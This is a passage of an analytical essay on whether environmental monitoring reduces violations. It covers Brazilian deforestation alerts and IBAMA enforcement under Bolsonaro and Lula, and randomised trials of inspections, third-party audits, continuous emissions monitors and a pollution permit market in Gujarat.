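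This assumption is more believable here than it would be in Europe. A 1750 treaty settled much of the border when maps still showed large parts of the region as unknown. In 1994 Brazil's president-elect hiked near the border and spent over an hour in Bolivia before anyone noticed. Slope and the distance to water, roads and towns are similar on both sides.

From 2001 to 2005, annual deforestation on the Brazilian side of the border was more than three times the rate on the other side. The gap disappeared in 2006 and returned in 2014, averaging about half its original size from then to 2020. It closed in 2006 because deforestation fell in Brazil, with no matching rise in the neighbouring countries, so ranchers don't seem to have simply moved their clearing to Bolivia.

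These dates match changes in Brazilian policy. In late 2004 the government launched its plan against deforestation, and in 2006 IBAMA's monitoring centre became fully operational and began sending satellite data to local offices. Until 2005, people who cleared unclaimed public land outside protected areas risked at most a fine, but under the plan they risked jail and the loss of their equipment.

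Enforcement began to weaken before the gap reopened. IBAMA lost 24% of its enforcement officers between 2010 and 2014. Its budget fell by about a third between 2013 and 2014, and by 2016 was 57% of its 2013 level. In 2012 Congress passed a new Forest Code with an amnesty for many landowners who had cleared too much forest before 2008, which gave others reason to hope for another amnesty.

INPE introduced weekday alerts in 2011, so IBAMA could learn of a clearing sooner in 2014 than in 2006, but deforestation still rose. In the formula, budget cuts lowered *a*, the chance that someone acts on an alert, and the amnesty probably lowered *s*, the chance that a sanction holds. Better detection raised *d*, but not enough to make up for these changes.

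Evidence from Brazil's protected areas supports the same conclusion. Until 2013, protected forest on the Brazilian side lost less tree cover than forest just across the border. Between 2014 and 2020 this difference shrank to about a third of its previous size, and Burgess and colleagues could no longer distinguish it from zero, even though the areas had kept their legal protection. Both the fall in deforestation and the later rise were also concentrated near roads and IBAMA's bases, where officers can reach a clearing, although forest near a road is also the most profitable to clear.

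The main weakness of the border comparison as evidence about monitoring is that it captures everything Brazil did differently from its neighbours. Brazil also created protected areas, singled out the municipalities with the worst records, and made farm credit depend on compliance with environmental law. The study was designed to measure the combined effect and does not try to separate the contribution of each policy. An economic crisis and a corruption scandal also hit Brazil from 2014. The study did check whether soybean prices could explain the earlier fall, and found that prices in Brazil and Bolivia moved almost in parallel through 2011.

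The evidence that Brazilian policy reduced deforestation is stronger than the evidence that deforestation returned because the policy weakened. About a tenth of the sample lies along straight borders, which colonial powers drew on a map without regard to rivers or hills, so the comparison there should be especially fair. On these stretches, the fall in deforestation after 2005 was even larger than elsewhere, but the rise after 2014 was not statistically significant, possibly because the sample was smaller.

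### Free alerts and the people who subscribe

GLAD alerts, which are free to everyone, make it possible to ask whether information helps when no particular official has to receive it.

Moffette, Alix-Garcia and colleagues compared deforestation in 22 tropical countries between 2011 and 2018, starting five years before the alerts began, and published their final results in 2021 as *Near Real-Time Forest Monitoring Can Decrease Deforestation*. They looked separately at whether GLAD covered a place and whether anyone had subscribed to alerts for it. To focus on people who might act, they excluded academics, staff of the World Resources Institute (which runs Global Forest Watch) and anyone who had subscribed to alerts for more than 100 million hectares.

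Satellite coverage alone made no measurable difference to forest loss. But in Africa, forest in areas where someone subscribed to alerts was 18% less likely to be lost after the subscription began, relative to the average for 2011 to 2016. The University of Maryland puts this at about 495 square kilometres of forest a year. The researchers found no robust effect in Asia or South America.

Moffette gave two reasons for the difference between continents (reported in Hamilton 2021, *Subscriptions to satellite alerts linked to decreased deforestation in Africa*). Countries such as Indonesia and Peru already had monitoring systems, so GLAD added less there than in Africa. Colombia and Venezuela, which made up a large part of the South American sample, also went through serious political unrest. Global Forest Watch adds that too few people in Asia may have used the alerts for an effect to show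 up. These explanations are reasonable, but the researchers arrived at them after seeing the results. Testing several continents also raises the chance that an effect found on only one is a fluke.

Subscribers also chose to subscribe, and a park that has just hired more rangers or received money from a donor is a likely place for somebody to sign up for alerts. Deforestation might then fall because of the rangers rather than the alerts. Comparing the same area before and after the subscription removes the effect of permanent differences, such as a remote location, but not of changes that happen at the same time as the subscription. Comparisons based on cloud cover avoid this problem because nobody chooses where or when it is cloudy.

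Global Forest Watch says the study was designed to find the smallest possible effect and that the true effect is probably larger. The study may underestimate the effect because it counts people who use the alerts without subscribing as non-users. But if subscribers were already becoming more active, that would bias the estimate upward, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

The effect was larger in protected areas and in concessions, where a company or the state holds recognised rights over the forest. These places usually have a rule to enforce and someone with a reason to enforce it. The alerts may therefore have helped people who could already act, but it is also possible that new rangers caused the effect and the alerts were introduced at the same time.

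### Officials with a reason to act

Whether officials act on an alert depends partly on what they gain from acting. Crop burning in India and Pakistan offers an unusual way to see this, because wind direction determines who breathes the smoke.

Farmers burn the stubble left after harvest to clear their fields quickly. The practice is illegal but common, and satellites record the fires regardless of wind direction. *Bureaucrat incentives reduce crop burning and child mortality in South Asia* (Dipoppa and Gulzar, 2024) combined a decade of data on fires and wind. Fires increased by 15% when the wind was most likely to carry the smoke into a neighbouring jurisdiction, and fell by 14.5% when it carried the smoke back over the officials' own jurisdiction.

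Detection and the law were the same in both cases, but the smoke would cause different amounts of trouble for the officials in charge. The inspection game represents this as a change in *r*, the enforcer's reward for acting. The effects were stronger where officials had stronger incentives and more capacity. That is hard to explain by farmers' possible reluctance to send smoke over their own neighbours, though such reluctance could produce a similar overall pattern. Dipoppa and Gulzar also found that action against burning deterred later polluters and reduced fires by a further 13%.

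Local authorities in China had often been able to tamper with pollution figures. The central government then set up a national network of air monitors that reported readings in real time, which changed the risks local officials faced. In *Informed Enforcement*, Axbard and Deng (2024) used the central government's rules for allocating monitors to separate the monitors' effect from that of local enthusiasm for clean air. They found that monitoring led local officials to take more action against polluting firms and choose targets better, and that pollution fell.

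The monitors measured a city's air, so they could not prove which factory had broken a rule. Local officials still had to find the culprit, but their superiors could now see the result if they did not. Axbard and Deng found that officials who faced performance incentives accounted for the effects, which were stronger where the data were harder to manipulate. Monitoring here made action more likely, whereas the compliance formula treats detection and action as separate. Monitoring that covers the enforcer as well as the polluter can therefore do more than the formula suggests, if someone above the enforcer cares about the readings.

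### Days without a monitor

Detection can also be the weak point, so governments may need to spend money on it as well as on enforcement. In the United States, for example, air pollution law carries serious consequences, but there are gaps in the monitoring.

Under the Clean Air Act, areas that break federal air-quality standards face stricter and more expensive regulation. For years, many of the monitors that measured fine particles took a sample only once every six days, on dates the EPA published in advance. Using satellite measurements, Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, found that particle pollution near these monitors was about 1.6% higher on unmonitored days.

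The average difference of 1.6% is small, but weather doesn't follow a six-day cycle that could explain it. The gap was also larger when pollution was high and a city was more likely to break the standard, which is when cities have the most reason to keep pollution down on monitored days. Cities issued more air-quality warnings on those days, and Zou takes this as a sign that local governments helped to coordinate the reductions. The satellite data cannot show which drivers or factories cut back.

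The schedule was more predictable than cloud cover over the Amazon. DETER can also still detect land cleared under cloud once the sky clears, whereas air pollution from an unmonitored day has dispersed by the next. Gaps in monitoring therefore do the most harm when violators can foresee them and the evidence doesn't last.

### Separating detection from enforcement

The ideal test of whether detection and enforcement depend on each other would improve detection in some places where enforcement is strong and in others where it is weak, then compare the results. The natural experiments here don't provide quite that comparison. The cloud studies compare different levels of detection, but only during a decade when IBAMA was fairly active. At Brazil's border, enforcement weakened while detection improved, but credit rules, penalties and the economy were also changing.

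The Chinese monitors are the closest to the ideal comparison, because similar equipment had more effect where officials had something to gain from acting. But those incentives were not randomly assigned, and officials who had them may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as ambition or support from their superiors.

Applying the cloud method to later years could provide a more direct test. The data in both Assunção and colleagues and Araujo and colleagues end in 2016, before the sharp fall in IBAMA's fines from 2020 to 2022. If officers were ignoring most alerts in those years, DETER's ability to detect a clearing should have made little difference, and the link between clouds and deforestation should have weakened or disappeared. If the link stayed as strong, ranchers would seem to fear the satellite for some other reason, perhaps because banks and meat companies can also read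 the alerts.

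## Randomised trials: changing the monitoring or changing its consequences

When a lottery decides which factories get extra inspections, the selected factories and the rest should be alike in everything else, including how ambitious their local officials are. If pollution differs between the two groups, the inspections are the likely cause. Researchers can also improve the information while leaving the penalties alone, or do the reverse, which is rarely possible in natural experiments based on cloud cover or borders.

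Several of these trials took place in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where a group of economists worked for years with the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. India's pollution limits are strict, and the board can close a plant or have its electricity cut off, but many of the about 20,000 plants it oversees break the limits.

### More inspections, same penalties

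In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) doubled the inspection rate at a group of plants, raising it to the minimum the rules already prescribed. They chose the plants at random, whereas inspectors normally decide for themselves which plants to visit. The board's penalties stayed the same.

In the trial, the board was more than twice as likely to inspect plants in the treatment group as other plants, and more than twice as likely to cite them for breaking the limits. However, plants in the treatment group complied only slightly more often than the others.

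The likely reason is that the extra visits mostly found violations the board rarely punishes. Duflo and colleagues report that the board became no more likely to identify the extreme polluters it does punish, such as plants emitting five times the limit. In board records that the economists collected for a related trial, the board threatened closure or ordered a disconnection in fewer than 10% of cases when a plant was over the limit by less than half, and in over 70% when a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold. Most of the new citations were therefore for violations where the sanction in the compliance formula was close to zero.

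The trial also gives some idea of how much inspectors' own judgement helps. When the board chooses which plants to inspect, it visits half of all plants less than once a year and may visit the ones it expects to be dirtiest ten times. Using a model fitted to the trial's data, Duflo and colleagues estimate that the inspections the board chooses reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. In an earlier version of the paper, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014) estimated that an average inspection cost a plant in the treatment group about half as much as it cost a plant in the control group.

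Taking discretion away from inspectors would have made inspections in Gujarat less effective, although reformers often favour doing so because officials can use their discretion to spare polluters. The board was choosing whom to inspect based on poor information, however, and the model implies that better monitoring would reduce emissions. That prediction depends on the board being able to use what it learns, which later turned out to be a problem.

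### Auditors paid by the plants they audit

The board also gets information from private audits. In 1996 the Gujarat High Court concluded that inspections were failing and ordered heavily polluting plants to get a yearly environmental audit. A team from a private firm visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollution and reports to the plant and the board. The scheme has safeguards. For example, an audit firm may work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board can withdraw its licence for inaccurate reports. But the plant chooses and pays the auditor.

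Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time) for an audit, but taking and analysing all the samples at a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably reporting measurements they had never made.

For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues sent staff from engineering colleges to repeat the auditors' measurements and find out how many of the reports were false. At plants under the usual system, auditors had put 93% of readings for airborne particles within the limit, but the engineers found 59% above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings lay between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Auditors seem to have picked numbers that would pass without looking suspiciously good. They also overstated pollution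 at some very clean plants, presumably because inventing a number was cheaper than measuring one. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. For half of them, the economists changed the auditors' incentives in several ways at once:

- A lottery assigned each plant its auditor.
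- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers rechecked a random 20% of readings without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked for plants in both groups at the same time, and they reported more honestly at the plants where the new rules applied. This makes it unlikely that the trial simply attracted better auditors.

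The treatment plants then polluted less than the control plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in a separate survey about six months after the last audits. This result is less solid than the one on honesty. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and air pollution did not change significantly. The estimate also depends heavily on a few very dirty control plants. Capping the top 1% of readings shrinks it to 0.11 standard deviations, though those plants had bad records and the readings were probably real.

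Although the reform made auditors much more honest, the share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. This was because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most reason to expect closure or disconnection if the board learned how much they polluted. Plants slightly over the limit could expect a letter or a citation, and they carried on as before.

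The trial therefore supports better monitoring in a place where some violators already faced real penalties. In the year before it began, the board had cut off the utilities of about a tenth of the plants in the sample. But it had done very little with the audits because it didn't believe them. An industry group had gone to court to have the audits abolished, arguing that the board never followed them up. Officials have good reason not to act on unreliable reports, so some apparent failures of enforcement may be caused by poor monitoring.

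Nobody can tell from this trial which change mattered most. Reported pollution at treatment plants jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the money helped, but every auditor in the scheme got the new terms at once. The economists argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor who faces no rechecks can collect a higher fee and still invent the readings, and an auditor who needs the plant to hire him again has a reason to be lenient even if someone occasionally rechecks his work. The trial also lasted only two years, and in a permanent scheme the engineers might begin to collude with the auditors.

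Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and had a benefit of $7,300. In every market for outside audits that they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor. The same conflict of interest can arise when an AI developer pays for its own audit.

### Continuous monitors that couldn't justify a fine

Continuous emissions monitors measure the particles leaving a plant's chimney and send the readings to the regulator in real time, without relying on an auditor who has the plant as a client. EPIC India's *Continuous Emissions Monitoring Systems* describes a trial of them at 373 factories in Surat that burn solid fuel, mostly coal. A lottery decided which plants would install the monitors first, so that researchers could compare them with plants still waiting.

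IGC's *Building environmental regulation that enables growth* reports that the monitors had no effect on emissions in the short term. Of all the trials, this one comes closest to improving detection alone, because the board could in principle watch a plant all day instead of visiting it once a year.

The main reason appears to be legal. *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2025) explains that the board could penalise a plant only using samples collected in person. India's central regulator told 17 highly polluting industries to install monitors in 2014, but CEEW's *Continuous emission monitoring systems and state OCEMS portals India* describes periodic manual measurement as the only legally approved method. Under these rules, the board could not impose penalties remotely in the way IBAMA imposes embargoes.

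The board could still have used the monitoring data to choose where to send its inspectors. This might have been valuable, given how much the board's own choices improved on random visits. But Greenstone and colleagues note that regulators have made little use of the national programme's data in enforcement. Plants in Surat had no particular reason to expect anything different.

One reservation is that many plants were failing to transmit readings reliably, even in the months before the next trial began, so the board probably knew less than the design of the system suggests. Plants might have behaved differently if they had been required to send complete data, but they had little reason to send it while the readings had no consequences for them.

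### A price on every kilogram

In 2019 the board attached a consequence to the readings by creating a market in permits to pollute. Greenstone and colleagues helped design the market and tested it on 318 plants in and around Surat, all of which had to install continuous monitors. A lottery put 162 plants into the market and left the other 156 under the old system of spot inspections.

The board capped the total weight of particles that plants in the market could emit. Each permit covered one kilogram. The board gave plants 80% of the permits free and auctioned the rest, and plants could then trade them. After each period of four to six weeks, plants had one more week to buy any permits they lacked. The board then compared each plant's permits with its emissions.

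A plant that fell short paid 200 rupees for each missing permit. Permits never traded above about 16 rupees at auction, so the fine was at least twelve times the price of a permit. The board also collected a deposit in advance, 200,000 rupees for most plants, and deducted fines from it. No official had to decide whether a violation deserved a fine or spend years trying to collect it, as IBAMA does. In the formula, this design moves both the chance of action and the chance that the sanction holds towards 1.

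Plants didn't benefit from switching off the monitor either, because the board replaced missing readings with a high estimate, which became more punitive the more data a plant failed to send. The American cities that polluted more on unmonitored days faced no such rule.

Two plants broke the rules in the first period. One paid its fine and topped up its deposit. The other had never paid a deposit, and the board ordered it to close. It reopened two weeks later, after posting the deposit and paying a penalty of 652,000 rupees, more than ten times what the permits would have cost. So even automatic fines depended on an authority willing to shut a factory. A standard deposit would have covered the fines on only about 1,000 kilograms of excess emissions, roughly what an average plant emits in a month.

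After that, plants almost always complied. Over ten periods, they held enough permits 99% of the time, or 97% without the extra permits the board granted to plants that had stayed shut after a COVID-19 lockdown. Before the market, 66% of the same plants had met the old standard. These figures measure different things because a dirty plant can comply with the market's rules by buying permits, but under the old standard it had to reduce the concentration of its smoke.

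The comparison of emissions is more informative. Greenstone and colleagues report that plants in the market emitted 20% to 30% less than control plants. (They estimated the effect in logarithms, and converting exactly gives about 16% to 27%.) The estimates vary with how one fills in missing readings, because control plants were slower to send complete data.

Both groups had monitors, so the difference between them shows what the market added to monitoring. Besides penalties, the market changed what was regulated: its plants were held to the total weight of their emissions, while control plants were judged on the concentration on the day of a visit. Plants in the market could also trade permits, and the cap turned out to be stricter than the old rules even before the board lowered it from 280 tonnes a month to 170. A stricter rule with the old enforcement might have achieved some of the same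 reduction, although the record of the old rules gives little reason to expect much. To isolate the effect of automatic fines, the trial would have needed another group that kept the old limit and paid a fixed fine whenever its monitor showed a violation.

Compliance was also cheap, which helped. The old system had got plants to install filters but had often failed to make them run the filters properly. Nearly every plant already owned some pollution-control equipment, so cutting emissions mostly meant using and maintaining it. Trading reduced the cost further, by an estimated 11% for the same total emissions, because plants that could cut emissions cheaply cut more and sold their spare permits. When a plant saves so little by breaking the rule, a moderate expected loss is enough to deter it.

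### The same violation, reported in public

Outsiders can also put pressure on the officials who receive an alert. *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues, 2024) studied this in China, where monitors at large industrial plants record violations of emission standards. Some violating firms faced public appeals to the regulator on social media, and others faced private appeals.

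Public appeals substantially reduced violations and emissions. Private appeals had a smaller effect, which *Does Citizen Participation Affect Environmental Governance in China?*, a summary from Stanford University's research centre SCCEI, describes as marginal. When public appeals had more likes and shares, regulators were 40% more likely to reply in writing and 65% more likely to investigate on site.

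Private and public appeals give the regulator much the same information, so information cannot explain much of the difference in their effects. But a public appeal also lets other people see whether the regulator responds. Buntaine and colleagues found that public appeals seemed to shift regulators' attention from promoting economic growth to avoiding unrest over pollution.

This mechanism differs from the loss of reputation in the compliance formula, where customers punish the violator directly. The Chinese regulators already had the power to investigate and penalise, and publicity made them more willing to use it. The trial is not evidence that a post on social media would work where the regulator has no inspectors, or where officials don't worry about public anger.

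If an agency can handle only a fixed number of cases, a public complaint about one factory may draw inspectors away from another. To check this, the researchers randomly varied the share of firms that received appeals in each prefecture. Pollution at the remaining firms did not rise to cancel out the gains. The regulators apparently had some spare capacity, or could find it when people were watching.

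### Satellite alerts and village patrols in Peru

Where the state has few officers on the ground, local people may be able to do part of their work. Slough, Kopas and Urpelainen (2021) tested this in a trial with 76 Indigenous communities in the Peruvian Amazon. In randomly selected communities, residents trained to monitor the forest, received monthly satellite deforestation alerts and earned money for patrolling.

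Internet access was poor, so couriers carried the alert data by river on USB drives. The monitors loaded the coordinates onto smartphones and walked to the site to see what had happened. If someone had cleared the forest without permission, the community could decide together whether to confront the people responsible or report them to the authorities. A community willing to confront a neighbour may reasonably prefer to leave drug traffickers to the police.

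Communities with patrols lost about 50% less tree cover than the control communities in the first year, but only about 20% less in the second. Patrols may have become less diligent, or the people clearing the forest may have learned to avoid them. The change may also be ordinary variation, which is hard to distinguish from a fading effect with only two years of data. The first-year figure is therefore a poor guide to what a permanent programme would achieve.

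Every community that received the alerts also received training and pay, so the trial can't show how much the satellites contributed. Paid patrols might have done some good without them. Still, deforestation fell here, where somebody carried the alerts into the village and paid people to follow them up, whereas GLAD subscriptions had made no clear difference in South America. This suggests that the local delivery and paid follow-up may have mattered. The programme was also closer to enforcement than the word "monitoring" implies, since residents could decide on a response and sometimes carry it out themselves.

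### From factories and villages to other settings

Together, the two Surat trials provide the strongest support for the claim that detection needs consequences. They involved similar plants and the same kind of monitor, and plants did not respond to the monitors until the readings could cost them money. This is still a comparison between trials, since no single trial randomly assigned plants to no monitor, a monitor alone, or a monitor and a market.

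The Chinese and Peruvian results show that consequences can come from an embarrassed official or a group of neighbours who turn up at the clearing, as well as from a fine. But in each case, somebody with some power over the violator had to respond. Neither trial tested whether people comply merely because others have information about them.

The evidence from India is narrow despite the number of trials, because they all took place in one state with one regulator and involved largely the same economists. The inspection and audit trials ran at the same time on overlapping groups of plants, although the audit trial's pollution results exclude the plants that received extra inspections. The economists also sat on the committee that oversaw the Surat market, so the market had more expert help than an ordinary regulation gets.

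The market took nine years to set up. The economists first proposed one to Indian regulators in 2010, a government panel drafted technical standards for the monitors in 2013, and trading began in 2019. Gujarat has since brought the control plants into the scheme and opened a second market in Ahmedabad, which suggests that the board considered the scheme worthwhile. But Mongabay India's *Trading emissions to help cut air pollution more effectively* (2025) warns that other states may find the scheme hard to copy because their pollution boards are weak.

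Factories are also unusually easy to regulate because they have a known owner and a fixed address, and they need the government's permission to operate. The board could therefore demand a deposit and shut a plant that didn't pay. An oil company with a leaking well or a company that runs a large data centre is in a similar position, unlike somebody who clears public land in the Amazon under a false name. Peruvian villages may offer a better model for remote forests, but only where a community has a recognised claim to the land and can act together without endangering its members.

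Regulators who take part in trials like those in Gujarat have also agreed to let researchers change how they work and measure the results. An agency is unlikely to volunteer if the politicians in charge of it want it to do nothing. The Indian trials are therefore much better evidence about what a fairly willing regulator can achieve with better information or stronger powers than about places where the will is missing. The Chinese trial comes closer to testing political will, because it changed how much officials had to lose by ignoring a violation, but those officials still answered to a government that was worried about unrest.

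## What Brazil's authorities did with deforestation alerts

Brazil ran the same alert system under two governments with opposite attitudes to enforcement. Jair Bolsonaro, president from 2019 to 2022, complained of an "industry" of environmental fines. Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva returned to office in January 2023 and revived the anti-deforestation plan his first government launched in 2004. Alerts, fines and embargoes are mostly public, so outsiders can check how often an alert led to a sanction.

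### Alerts without a response, 2019–2020

MapBiomas, a network of universities, environmental groups and technology companies, checks alerts from several satellite systems against sharper images. It also collects the authorities' records and looks for a permit, an infraction notice or an embargo at the same place, as MapBiomas explains. (An infraction notice opens a case and usually carries a fine.)

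Coelho-Junior, Valdiones and colleagues (2022), in *Unmasking the impunity of illegal deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon*, used these alerts to study IBAMA's enforcement in 2019 and 2020. Nearly 99% of alerts involved some kind of violation, but IBAMA issued a notice or an embargo for 1.3% of alerts in the Amazon. According to Mongabay, those alerts covered 6.1% of the deforested area, so IBAMA was favouring larger clearings.

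Federal prosecutors took action on a further 1.15% of alerts, which is why news reports said that nobody had investigated 98% of them. That slightly overstates the case, because officials may have looked into some alerts and dropped them, and a notice with the wrong coordinates would not match its alert. But IBAMA did little better in the 11 municipalities that the government had prioritized, where it acted on 3% of 22,583 alerts, covering 12% of the deforested area.

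IBAMA had penalised only a minority of clearings in earlier years too, so a low response rate doesn't prove that enforcement had collapsed. The fall in infraction notices is stronger evidence. A Climate Policy Initiative report cited by Mongabay found 56% fewer notices in 2020 than in 2018. Deforestation rose by 47% over the same period, so notices per hectare cleared fell by about 70%.

The number of infractions for which offenders paid fines also fell by 94%, from an average of 688 a year between 2014 and 2018 to 44 a year in 2019 and 2020, according to a survey by the Federal University of Minas Gerais. Most payments concern notices from earlier years, so the fall probably means that old cases had stalled. A 2019 decree had added a conciliation stage before IBAMA could impose a fine. Maria Laura Canineu of Human Rights Watch told Mongabay that the conciliation hearings either didn't happen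 or took too long. In the compliance formula, both the chance of action and the chance that a sanction holds had fallen.

### The dispute over INPE's figures

In July 2019, when DETER's alerts were rising sharply, Bolsonaro said that INPE's figures were false and suggested that its director, Ricardo Galvão, might be working for a non-governmental organisation. Galvão defended the figures in public, and the government dismissed him in early August. INPE's slower annual survey later confirmed that deforestation had risen.

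INPE kept publishing alerts after the dismissal, so IBAMA and everyone else still had access to them. But the dismissal showed that a government can punish the people who run a monitoring system for what they find. Outside monitors offer some protection against this. Imazon, a research institute in the Amazon, runs its own satellite alerts, so to hide the increase the government would have had to silence Imazon and MapBiomas as well as INPE. The dispute also suggests that publicity put some pressure on the government, since it would otherwise have had little reason to contest the numbers. The pressure was evidently not enough to make it enforce the law.

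### Lack of money or lack of will?

IBAMA was short of resources. *Marked non-compliance with deforestation embargoes in the Brazilian Amazon* (da Silva et al., 2022) reports that the agency had 1,311 field inspectors in 2010 and 743 in 2019. Most of that decline came before Bolsonaro took office. Mongabay reports that the budget for monitoring land fell by 9.8% in 2020 and another 27.4% in 2021.

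But IBAMA spent only 41% of the R$219 million that Congress gave it for field inspections in 2021, according to the Climate Observatory, a coalition of environmental groups cited in AFP's *Brazil responds to less than 3% of deforestation alerts* (2022). Under previous governments, IBAMA had spent between 86% and 92%. Suely Araújo, a former head of the agency who now works for the Climate Observatory and was one of Coelho-Junior's co-authors, concluded that a lack of money was not really the problem. She blamed the government for destroying environmental policy.

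Araújo was a critic of the government, and there may be a more innocent explanation, which is that IBAMA had too few inspectors to spend its inspection budget. But the number of inspectors had been falling for years while IBAMA was still spending nearly all of its money. The government also paid for a military operation, which replaced the old anti-deforestation plan in 2019. Climate Policy Initiative judged that operation costly and said it failed to prevent deforestation or punish offenders.

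The conciliation stage is further evidence that the government was unwilling to enforce the law, because no budget cut forced it to add that stage. Given this and the spending figures, I think unwillingness better explains the sudden fall in enforcement after 2018. The loss of inspectors helps explain why enforcement was already weak before then.

In May 2022 Bolsonaro raised some penalties by decree. The maximum fine for falsifying documents to hide illegal logging went from R$1 million to R$50 million, and fines doubled for offences affecting conservation areas. Clearing in the Amazon was still 12% higher in 2022 than in 2021, according to MapBiomas, but the decree was in force for only seven months of that year, so the annual figure is a weak test of its effect.

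### Mato Grosso

The environment agency of Mato Grosso, the state that produces the most beef and soy in Brazil, began using near-real-time monitoring in the second half of 2019. In 2020 it issued 33% more infraction notices than the year before, nearly tripled the area it embargoed and imposed R$906 million in fines. Over 2019 and 2020, state agencies acted on 25% of the deforested area that the alerts covered, six times as much as federal agencies did in the state. More than half of the cleared land still drew no enforcement.

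Clearing increased all the same. Imazon measured 1,088 square kilometres in 2020 and 1,504 in 2021, the highest figure in ten years.

One reading is that the state's efforts failed. A comparison with other states makes them look better. The yearly figures in MapBiomas' *Relatório Anual do Desmatamento no Brasil* (2026) imply the following changes:

| State | 2019 to 2022 | 2022 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
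| Mato Grosso | +21% | −59% |
| Pará | +62% | −81% |
| Amazonas | +122% | −76% |

Clearing rose much less in Mato Grosso than in Pará and Amazonas while IBAMA was inactive, and fell less once IBAMA returned. We would expect this if state agencies had partly replaced IBAMA's enforcement. But other differences between the states could also explain it. Mato Grosso includes large areas of savanna, and permits overlap with 34% of the land cleared there since 2019, compared with 1% in Pará. Amazonas is also a newer frontier, where clearing might have accelerated anyway.

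Mato Grosso's recent record is just as mixed. MapBiomas found that clearing in the state rose by 8% in 2025, while it fell in most of Brazil. But NovoEste's *Desmatamento na Amazônia cai 36,87% no último ano* (2026) reports that the area under DETER alerts there fell by 49% in the year to July 2026.

Mongabay's *Amazon deforestation declines as Brazil reduces forest loss nationwide* (2026) reports that clearing in the Batelão Indigenous territory rose from around 5.5 hectares in 2024 to more than 567 in 2025. The figures came from the federal Indigenous agency's own remote monitoring centre. An Indigenous leader, Porokó Kayabi, said the community had received only promises.

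### Enforcement returns

From 2023 to 2025, IBAMA issued 81% more notices for offences against vegetation in the Amazon than from 2020 to 2022, according to the Brazilian government (2025). The number of fines rose by 63%, embargoes by 51% and the embargoed area by 49%. Official comparisons with 2022 alone vary. Lima, the environment ministry's secretary for deforestation control, put the increase in IBAMA's enforcement at 59%, while *Speech by Minister Marina Silva at a press conference* puts it at 80% for the Amazon.

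MapBiomas's figures show that people also cleared 65% less of the Amazon in 2023–2025 than in 2020–2022, so the number of notices per hectare cleared rose roughly fivefold. IBAMA also embargoed more than 5,000 square kilometres in the year to July 2025, according to Brasil de Fato's *Uneven Progress* (2025). That is close to the area cleared in the Amazon that year, although some of the embargoes were probably for older clearings.

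The latest figures all show a further decline, but they disagree about its size:

| Source | Period | Square kilometres | Change on previous period |
|---|---|---|---|
| INPE's annual survey, PRODES (preliminary) | August 2025 to July 2026 | 3,335 | −42% |
| INPE's alerts, DETER | August 2025 to July 2026 | 2,874 | −37% |
| Imazon's alerts | August 2025 to July 2026 | 2,702 | −23% |
| MapBiomas | Calendar year 2025 | 2,895 | −23.5% |

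EconoTimes' *Brazil Estimates Amazon Deforestation Fell 41.8% to a Record Low* (2026) reports that the PRODES estimate is the lowest since the survey began in 1988, well below the previous low of 4,571 square kilometres in 2012. INPE will replace the estimate with a final figure in the first half of 2027. The Imazon figures come from Sputnik Brasil's *Terras indígenas alcançam desmatamento zero em 60% dos territórios da Amazônia* (2026). The four sources' figures differ partly because MapBiomas covers the Amazon forest region, while the other three cover a larger administrative area.

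MapBiomas measured about 12,500 square kilometres of clearing in the Amazon in 2022 and 4,500 in 2023, so more than four-fifths of the decline up to 2025 happened in Lula's first year. IBAMA's extra helicopters and its record grant from the Amazon Fund came two years later and therefore can't explain most of the decline. IBAMA may have used its existing staff better, and landowners may have cut back because they expected the new government to punish them.

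### Prices, weather and buyers

Administrative records cannot prove that enforcement caused the fall. The cloud-cover studies make a causal link plausible, but their data end in 2016, and other things besides enforcement changed after 2022.

Lower beef and soy prices make new pasture and cropland less valuable, but prices were probably not the main cause of the Amazon's decline in clearing in 2023. They should also have reduced clearing in the Cerrado, the savanna to the south and east where farming is expanding fastest, yet MapBiomas measured a 67% increase there that year. The law allows much more clearing in the Cerrado, so federal enforcement can prevent less of it. Some farmers may also have moved their clearing from the Amazon to the Cerrado, in which case the national benefit was smaller than the Amazon figures suggest. Clearing fell in both regions in 2024 and 2025, and prices or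 some other nationwide influence could have contributed.

Clearing in strictly protected areas fell by 95% across Brazil between 2022 and 2025, compared with 53% for the country as a whole. This difference also suggests that enforcement contributed to the decline, because stricter enforcement should have its largest effect where almost no clearing is legal. A change in crop prices would not obviously affect parks more than farms.

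Weather is a poor explanation for the fall in deforestation in 2023. NASA compared the tropical fires of late 2026 with those of 2023 and of the 2015–16 El Niño, and drought makes forest easier to burn, so dry weather should have pushed deforestation up. It may still do so in the next figures, because the fires that began in September 2026 came after the period that the record-low estimate covers. INPE also counts burnt forest as deforested only when the canopy is lost and the forest's structure has collapsed, so the low estimate is a poor measure of fire damage.

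Private purchasing agreements probably helped to some extent. Under the soy moratorium, traders agreed not to buy soy grown on recently cleared land in the Amazon. But the moratorium and similar agreements for cattle were already in place when deforestation rose under Bolsonaro, so they can't explain the reversal by themselves. A basic weakness, according to Human Rights Watch (2022), is that companies do not reliably trace their indirect suppliers. A rancher on illegally cleared land can sell calves to a ranch with a clean record, which can then sell the grown cattle to a meatpacker.

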